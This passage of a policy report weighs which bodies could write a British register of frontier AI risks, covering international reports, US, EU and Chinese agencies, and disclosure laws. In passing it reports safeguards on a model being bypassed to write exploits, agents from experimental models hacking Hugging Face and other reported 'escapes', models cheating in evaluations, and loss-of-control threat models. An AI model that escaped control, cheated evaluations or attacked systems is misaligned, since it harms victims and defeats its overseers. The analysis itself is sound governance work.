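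Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledge in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that yearly publication is too slow. In it they announced a "Key Update" to the first full edition, only nine months after that edition appeared. The best systems' time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to more than two hours between January and August 2025. The update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio and colleagues issued another in November 2025, on safeguards and risk management.

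The team can therefore publish quickly when it chooses a single theme. A register would need somebody to watch every entry all the time, because a new finding about cyberattacks might arrive in the month the writers had set aside for biology.

### Eight risks in three groups

Bengio and colleagues concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They sort them into three groups:

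| Group | Risks |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Criminal use of AI-generated content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of the labour market; harm to people's autonomy |

The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The report has since dropped these subjects, both to focus on the areas with the most uncertainty and because other bodies deal with them. A British register that copied the eight headings would therefore omit biased decisions, which the government's own *Chronic Risks Analysis* includes.

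The register's author would also have to define the terms again. The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic" for the effects of widespread AI use across society, while the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most powerful models. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would be malicious use under the report and a systemic risk under the Act.

### How the report grades evidence on cyberattacks

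The International AI Safety Report judges whether AI has made cyberattacks worse by looking first at how each kind of attack changed between 2024 and 2025, then at what AI systems can do and who has used them. It also covers phishing and influence operations for comparison.

| Activity | Trend | AI's part in the trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising; identity-based attacks grew 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely contributed |
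| Influence operations | Steady at a high level | Likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Rising; ransomware attacks on industrial organisations grew 87% in a year | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
| Development of new attacks | Rising; attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner | Appears to have contributed, but probably secondary |

In the row on theft, Bengio and colleagues are careful not to overstate AI's role in the 87% rise. They give it a small part because the evidence showed only that AI could help attackers and had sometimes done so. They add that a recorded rise in attacks may partly reflect better detection. A careless author could have put the figure in a register as evidence of AI risk, which would have alarmed an electricity company.

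The grades are easy to misuse, though. "Very likely" in the table means that AI very likely contributed to a past trend. It isn't a forecast of, say, a phishing attack on a particular company in the next two years, so nobody could convert it into one of the UK's likelihood bands. The table also defines the grades in words, without percentages. The IPCC attaches numbers to such terms: "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A register should do the same, because readers otherwise supply their own numbers.

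Much of the evidence comes from companies. In November 2025, for instance, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a break-in, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. The International AI Safety Report could include this case because the developer chose to disclose it.

The International AI Safety Report takes no position on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, but it explains what the answer depends on, such as who gets access to the best models. Hospitals and power companies also need assurance that an AI security tool is reliable before they install it, while criminals can use tools without that assurance.

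The International AI Safety Report treats the much deeper disagreement about loss of control in a similar way. Some experts think outcomes such as human extinction are plausible, and others think they are implausible. The report breaks the dispute into three questions: whether AI systems will become able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. This breakdown would be very useful in an entry that the register's author had marked "not scored", because evidence on any of the three questions could be a reason to score it.

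The chapter on cyberattacks could supply much of an entry on the electricity grid. It describes the hazard, the criminal and state groups that use AI, the stages of an attack, the existing safeguards and the gaps in the evidence. It doesn't estimate how likely an attack on a British operator is or how many homes would lose power. Bengio and colleagues note that risks may appear differently in countries with different infrastructure and institutions, so a national author would have to make those estimates anyway.

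### The evidence dilemma

The report's central idea is the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting while people remain exposed. Bengio and colleagues say it arises because scientists can't yet predict or explain much of what models do, and because developers don't share everything they know. Slow government procedures and competition between companies worsen the dilemma, even when good evidence exists.

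Biological weapons are an example of this dilemma. The most direct experiment would ask novices to make a weapon with an AI model's help, but that could break national security laws or an international treaty, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies with these substitutes found little or no benefit from AI, but they had few participants, and newer models soon made the results out of date. A later study by Anthropic found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help compared with the internet alone. Governments that relied on the early studies would have been reassured by results about models that hardly anyone still used, and the evidence that corrected them came from a developer.

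Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including trade secrets and security. But secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on data the company had no right to use. Training data also matter for safety. Researchers have found that removing material about biological threats can stop a model from learning it, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless they can see the data.

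Independent scientists can't simply build a similar model to study, because training a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If the growth continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The writers can describe these gaps but can't close them, because they have no right to information from any company. The closest they came to new research for the 2026 edition was forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios with the OECD. Both concerned what AI may be able to do, not how much harm it will cause.

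A register could ease the dilemma, because an entry is much easier to reverse than a law. If the author lists a risk on weak evidence and later studies show that the risk is small, the author can lower the score the same week. This advantage shrinks if each entry creates expensive duties for developers, who would then want stronger evidence before the author added anything.

### Which governments back it

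The United States has moved away from the report. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) listed the US Department of Commerce on its advisory panel. The first full edition, published in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), named an American among the nominees of 30 countries. The 2026 list has 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The Department of Commerce has not explained why.

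The US government's refusal to support the report did little practical harm, because American developers still reviewed the draft and most of the evidence was public. It could do more harm politically, because if a British register relied on the report for an entry about an American model, the model's developer could point out that its own government had refused to support the source.

Even the governments that backed the report committed themselves to very little. Each nominated someone who gave technical advice, but the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent any government's views, so their ministers can still reject any statement in it.

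### The UN's panel

The UN has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has wider political support. According to the United Nations, its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applications. The Secretary-General proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them. IISD, a research institute, reports that they will serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and that China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The panel's job is to write annual reports and shorter briefs on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and to present its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting.

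The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. Its central warning was that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also included a version of the evidence dilemma, that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The resemblance isn't surprising, since Bengio was one of the two signatories of the report's accompanying message. The report then informed the first Global Dialogue, which brought together all 193 UN member states in Geneva, according to the think tank Brookings.

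The UN panel would be a worse author for a register of frontier risks. It covers seven broad fields, including agriculture, human rights and culture, so the most capable models are only part of its work. The UN chose its members for balance between regions, sexes and levels of technological development. This balance helps countries without large AI companies trust the results, but it doesn't give the panel the right to test models.

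The two bodies also involve industry differently. Developers review Bengio's report from outside the writing team, while the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists employees of Microsoft and Google DeepMind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a separate industry council to keep the panel informed about new risks, and another for civil society. It also proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. An outside industry council would be safer for a register that might impose duties on developers, because readers could see which advice came from companies and what the register's author did with it.

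### What line-by-line approval would add

The IPCC gives governments much more control over the wording. Scientists write its reports, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily reject the findings later, so diplomats can discuss what to do without first arguing about whether the planet is warming.

The IPCC's approval meeting usually lasts only a week or two. A full round of its reports takes six or seven years, mostly because scientists have so much research to assess and so many review comments to answer. But a register of frontier AI risks might need changes every month, and delegates from nearly every country can't meet that often.

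Government approval would do more harm to the wording. Suppose the draft said that downloadable Chinese models could do what the best American models had done six months earlier, and that users could easily remove their safeguards. Chinese delegates would have a reason to soften the part about safeguards, and American delegates might object to the comparison. Because the IPCC works by consensus, one determined government can hold up a sentence until the others accept something vaguer. In 2026 the United States declined to support the report, even though it did not have to approve the wording. Under the IPCC's procedure, the same reluctance could have delayed the whole summary.

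Governments could instead approve the parts that change slowly, such as the list of hazards and the rules for scoring them, and leave new evidence to the scientists. They would then agree to the method before knowing which country's companies the scores would embarrass. For a British register, Parliament could approve the method without other governments, but American developers would probably accept the scores more readily if their own government had helped design the method.

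### What a British register could take from it

The report would make a good scientific basis for a register. The register's author could use its main headings, its explanations of why experts disagree, and its assessment of public evidence. Developers would also find it awkward to call that assessment eccentric after their own staff had reviewed it.

The International AI Safety Report shouldn't be the register, even with a permanent staff and monthly updates. Those changes would make it fast enough but wouldn't give it the confidential evidence a register needs. If AISI or a developer gave the writers confidential test results, the writers could not show them to reviewers from 29 countries, including China. They would have to either leave the results out or weaken the open review that makes the report credible by publishing conclusions that most reviewers couldn't check.

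Parliament could give the report legal force by requiring developers to take account of it, as it does with Ofcom's risk profiles. But the chair, a professor in Montréal, is ultimately responsible for the text, and no British minister or voter can remove him. Legal force could also make companies' reviewers less candid, as it could with the developers whose models AISI tests. The writers currently avoid recommending policies, which probably makes it easier for countries with very different policies to take part.

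The report could still act as a check on whoever writes the register. The law could require the register's author to explain publicly every important difference from the report's latest edition. Some differences would have innocent causes, such as newer test results or the strength of Britain's electricity grid. But if ministers had pressed for a lower score to protect a trade deal, the author would have to invent a scientific reason for it, and more than 100 experts could recognise a bad one.

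## Could an agency in Washington, Brussels or Beijing write it?

The *International AI Safety Report* has no power over any developer. A government can stop a company from selling or exporting a model, and companies usually answer questions from officials who can do that. Nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, and most of the American ones want to sell in the EU, so agencies in Washington, Brussels and Beijing might obtain information that AISI can only ask for.

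### The American testing centre

CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches a presidential order to use "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

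Although the centre has been renamed, it still tests whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its leadership has been less steady. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was director for four days before officials pushed him out and Chris Fall took over.

Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. ExecutiveGov reports that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers had often reduced or removed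 safeguards for the tests.

CAISI's position resembles AISI's. The Next Web describes CAISI as having fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority, so a developer could stop cooperating without breaking any law. The administration didn't disclose the details of the agreements, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

CAISI discloses less of what it finds than AISI does. Its recent public assessments include those of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (in NIST's list of publications) and GLM-5.2 (in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Outsiders have seen much less of what CAISI learned from unreleased American models.

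In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd raised the reports in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so the pause probably either ended or didn't cover Chinese models. Either way, officials outside CAISI could decide what the public learned from its tests.

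CAISI's official duties would also limit a register. NIST instructs it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It has been adding to its tools for these, including DualChem, a new test from Scale AI that should help agencies judge a model's chemical risks (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Loss of control is harder to demonstrate in advance, although CAISI has published research on models that cheat in evaluations.

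The same list of duties includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A CAISI official who described an American model as dangerous could give those governments a reason to regulate it.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump gave the leading role in testing for cyber risks to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't name CAISI, but it requires officials to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST.

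Under the order, the NSA, the Treasury and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which are organisations that the government and the developer together choose for early access.

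Thirty days would be enough for many automated tests, since METR's evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks. It would be too short for a large study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. The timing is good for a register, though, because the government sees the model before any outside user does.

The order covers too little for a full register because its test measures only cyber capabilities. The NSA's test would miss a new model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. A designation also shows only that a model passed a threshold, whereas a register entry must explain how the harm could happen, how likely it is and how severe it would be.

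For cyberattacks alone, however, the NSA may be the best-placed author. In the earlier calculation for an electricity operator, the NSA's spying would help estimate how many attempts attackers make, and its tests would help estimate how often they succeed. The order also created a clearinghouse where officials and companies find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs. The clearinghouse's records could show how long operators typically leave a flaw open.

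The NSA wants more access to AI models than the order gives it. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

On 4 August the White House showed companies the framework for carrying out the order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people familiar with the meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but that it defines neither term clearly. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, so the framework may be somewhat broader than the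 order.

Nolan's sources also believed that the framework left out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. CAISI can download and test those anyway. Developers would reportedly submit models nearly ready for launch, so officials would learn little about what happened during months of internal use. Limiting employees' access during the review might reduce the danger from internal use for those 30 days.

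### How voluntary is it?

The order forbids officials to read it as authorising compulsory licences for new models. Some people involved wanted mandatory testing, but the order made testing voluntary. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, who advises the president from outside the White House, with securing both the voluntary design and a shorter testing period.

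On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law, the Export Control Reform Act, against Anthropic. Its letter required the company to get a licence before sharing two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with any foreign national. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, explains that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no way to check its users' nationalities in that time. The company suspended both models for everyone.

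The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write code that exploited them. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but a register with an entry on each ability would have let officials check whether other models could do the same before they acted. A senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not carried out a review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

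On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after the first letter. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a model.

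On the day of the second letter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, as the government had requested. The administration approved a wider release less than two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but OpenAI confirmed the government's request in its announcement.

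Developers can still legally refuse a request to test their next model, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's main product in 90 minutes will think hard before doing so. This pressure would help a register's author get access to a model, though not necessarily candid answers about it.

The administration also relies on persuasion. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the president and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It would add little to a register, because the auditors' reports go to each company's own directors.

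### Brussels has the clearest legal powers

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models from any country once their providers place them on the European market. Its toughest duties cover models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations).

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

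The AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The second ground would be especially useful to a register's author, because it doesn't require evidence that the company has broken a rule. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its recall.

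A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI providers, supports this work. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" explaining its reasons, which can lead to an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Similar alerts could prompt provisional entries in a register, since outside scientists may notice a danger before officials do.

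The EU also has a short list of frontier risks. Its Code of Practice of July 2025 offers developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the chapter on safety must assess four risks for every model in the systemic class:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks. The list resembles the headings of a register, but under the Code developers supply the evidence and scores for their own models. Ofcom's risk profiles go further and show which of a company's features are linked to each harm.

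The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show how well they work against a company that resists. In the year before that, the Commission promised to help companies that signed the Code and not to penalise them for early gaps. It now has to decide how much to demand from companies it has treated as partners.

The AI Office's powers have a large gap, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer in California could use a powerful model internally for months before the AI Office had a clear right to examine it. A company that disliked the AI Office's demands could also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama model that could interpret images, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. Exclusion from the European market is a stronger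 threat than exclusion from the British one, because the European market is much larger, but it would not affect a developer that wanted to keep its best model for itself.

The reports that EU law requires from developers could reduce this gap. But the AI Office would need a wider mandate to write a register, because its powers are for checking whether companies obey the AI Act. Officials can demand information for that purpose, and the Act requires them to protect trade secrets.

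### Beijing already has a catalogue

China has issued the closest thing to an official list of AI risks. A standards committee, TC260, published the first version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state internet regulator. A second version followed a year later.

The second version sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and those from its wider effects on society. The first group includes poisoned training data and models whose decisions nobody can explain. The second includes cyberattacks and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The third includes lost jobs and emotional dependence on AI. The framework also covers AI systems escaping human control, so it is broader than the EU's four risks and much broader than the NSA's test.

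An appendix to the framework proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. These are sensible factors, and the last would help an author notice when half a country's hospitals depended on the same model. However, the framework doesn't apply them to particular models and publish the results.

The framework briefly describes each risk and matches the risks with countermeasures for developers and users, without giving test scores, probabilities or sources. The regulator may have better evidence that it hasn't published, but a reader can't tell whether an entry rests on an experiment, an incident or the committee's opinion. Chinese experts could write a well-informed entry on biological weapons, and readers couldn't distinguish it from a guess.

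The framework is guidance, with no penalty for ignoring it, and China's binding rules are in other documents. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must register many of their services with the regulator and assess their security first. A technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.

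That is a working example of a risk list with legal consequences, and companies must follow it in practice because they can't launch without registering. But it deals mostly with what a chatbot says and mostly leaves out bioweapons and loss of control, which appear in a separate catalogue that has no legal force. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that don't offer their models to the public in China, so they don't cover internal use.

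A British register could avoid this split by attaching duties to its most severe entries first. Chinese officials have years of practice making companies test for particular risks before launch, and much of that procedure would work equally well for testing hacking ability.

### The three on the five tests

| Test | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Best: American models before release, and Chinese open-weight models by download | Strong legal rights, but mainly for models on the European market | Compulsory filings from Chinese companies that serve the public |
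| Expertise | Strong on hacking and weapons, with classified knowledge | Independent experts can supplement the AI Office's staff | Hard to judge, because the framework shows no test results |
| Independence | Weak: political officials can stop publication | Better: the scientific panel is independent of developers, though the Commission takes the decisions | Weak: the state internet regulator directs the work |
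| Speed | Up to 30 days for a review, but no public register to update | Alerts could be quick; formal enforcement is likely to be slower | A year between the first two versions of the framework |
| Legal effect | None from the tests themselves, though export controls can stop a model | Fines, restrictions and recalls under the AI Act | None from the framework; strong from separate rules on public services |

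The United States would produce the best-informed register, and the EU would probably produce the most trustworthy one. If US government tests showed that a model could attack power stations, European officials might have the legal power to act on that result but never see it. Of the three, only China has published a broad catalogue of risks, but it did so without showing the evidence others would need to rely on it.

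### What a home government can do

Washington's advantage comes mostly from geography. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, most of their senior staff and much of their computing power in the United States. The US government can restrict their exports, buy or refuse their products, and call their executives to a meeting. Britain can do little of this to an American company, even one with a large office in London.

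A home government can also decide what other governments see. The June letter cut off foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). In September, the White House's request to withhold new models interrupted AISI's access too. In October, the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders didn't know whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A British agency writing the register could therefore lose evidence because of a US rule it had never read.

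China has similar leverage over DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but much less over American developers, which don't offer their leading models there. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' weights, Washington and London would lose their easiest way of testing Chinese AI, and only Beijing could demand access to the models.

A home government's leverage over its AI companies gives it evidence, but also reasons to misuse that evidence. It wants those companies to win abroad, and it may have disputes with some of them at home. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, months before the export controls. The controls may have been unrelated to that fight. But if an American register had rated Anthropic's models as more dangerous than a competitor's that summer, readers would have had good reason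 to ask whether the dispute had influenced the rating.

British officials would have fewer national champions to protect, so other countries might find their scores easier to believe. To get the evidence, Britain would need to offer Washington something in return, most obviously its intelligence on attackers and AISI's skill at defeating safeguards. Both are more useful to the Americans if AISI can test the models before criminals have them.

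## Could mandatory disclosures by developers supply the information?

Britain could pass a law requiring developers to report what they know, instead of bargaining for evidence. California, New York, Illinois and the EU already have such laws. Most are very new, but California's has been in force since January 2026, long enough for some of its weaknesses to become clear.

### What the laws require

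California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are covered companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Every covered developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone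 in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The legislature then amended it to resemble SB 53. The two laws now require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but New York has a shorter deadline for incident reports, 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers will also pay a share of the regulator's costs (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*), which would be a sensible way to fund a register too.

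Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its bill also set a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

In the EU, the AI Act sets the disclosure duties, and the Code of Practice adds detail for the companies that sign it. Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission could therefore learn of a powerful model while the developer is still training it. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it.

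| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who receives the reports | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | The AI Office |
| Time limit for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
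| Internal use | In frameworks and regular summaries | In frameworks | Probably in frameworks, since the law follows California's model | Mostly exempt until the model reaches the market |
| What the public can read | Frameworks, transparency reports and an anonymised annual report on incidents | Frameworks and transparency reports | Frameworks and a summary of each audit | Summaries of some documents |

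### California's reports on internal use

The summaries of risk from internal use are the most promising part of SB 53 for a register, because outsiders know least about a model while only its developer is using it. If a company found that the AI agents writing its code could bypass its security, it might have to tell a public body months before any customer could use the model.

However, the duty is weaker than it looks. A developer has to summarise "any assessment" it makes, but its own framework largely determines when it makes one. Summaries are due every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Even three months is a long gap given how fast models are improving. The developer also doesn't have to include its raw test results, so an official who doubted a summary would have only the company's description to rely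 on.

Cal OES must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need them, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 Cal OES must produce an anonymised report every year, but only on critical safety incidents, so the public may never learn anything from the summaries. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. SB 53 contains no similar provision for the summaries, and it doesn't mention foreign governments.

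A British body writing the register therefore couldn't count on getting the summaries from California. Parliament could instead require developers that do business in Britain to send the British government the same summaries on the same day. This would add little work for the companies, because they would already have written the summaries. The White House might object, as it did to AISI's early tests.

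Even the anonymised annual reports could mislead the register's author. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's computers, and the company reports the escape to California, New York and Illinois. If all three states published anonymous totals, the author might count one escape as three and would have no company names to help catch the mistake.

### What has arrived so far

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a portal where companies and members of the public can file reports. Outsiders don't know how many reports have arrived. If five large developers had each filed a summary every three months, Cal OES would have nearly 20 by now, but it could have far fewer. In August 2026 California's tracker, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no annual report, because the first isn't due until 1 January 2027.

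The quality of the confidential filings is also unknown, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May gives some reason for concern. Anthropic published that report knowing that experts would read it, and a summary that only a few officials will see could easily be worse.

### The attack that nobody had to report

California's SB 53 had its first serious test in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents running on experimental models and lasted about two and a half days. Yet the state said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen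 SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of these triggered the law either.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which nobody gets hurt is reportable mainly if a model deceives its developer to evade controls. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

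If a foreign intelligence agency stole a leading model tomorrow, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to tell Cal OES until someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice treats such a theft as a serious incident in itself and gives the company five days to report it. California's Department of Technology must review parts of SB 53 every year, but only those that determine which models and companies the law applies to, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The legislature would have to act separately to change what counts as an incident.

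The 15-day period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, and California alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. A company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to report than a careful one, so it would look safer if the register used the number of reports as a measure of danger.

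California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to other laws. At the start of October he announced a subpoena for more details about OpenAI's security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations, according to Johnson (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta said OpenAI had also given too little detail about dozens of other incidents (*'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

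No court has ruled on these allegations. But the officials making them had subpoena powers, and the company was based in their state, yet four months after the attack they were still complaining about missing information. A register that relied on lawsuits for its evidence would usually be out of date.

### Which fields could the reports fill?

SB 53 and New York's law may not cover the risk in the entry on criminals who attack an electricity operator for ransom. SB 53 would probably not treat a one-day blackout in one town as a catastrophic risk, because the damage is too small. Its definition also covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed the model step by step, the attack would be excluded even if it blacked out half the country. New York uses the same definition, so a developer could obey both laws and report nothing about one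 of the most likely ways for criminals to use its model. The EU's Code is better because it also requires developers to assess the risk of cyberattacks by people.

For the risks that the laws do cover, the reports would fill the fields of an entry roughly as follows.

| Field | Would the reports fill it? | What would be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Mostly | Hazards that the company didn't look for |
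| Capability needed | Partly | A threshold that means the same thing for every company |
| Who or what causes the harm | Rarely | Criminals' and hostile states' intentions |
| Path from model to harm | Partly, after an incident | Paths that nobody has used yet |
| Existing safeguards | Mostly, for the developer's own | The defences of hospitals, banks and power companies |
| Likelihood | No | The number of attackers and their chance of success |
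| Severity | No, except for harm that has already happened | Estimates for larger events |
| Confidence | Partly, if outside testers took part | Test conditions and raw results |
| What would change the score | Partly | Warning signs outside the company |

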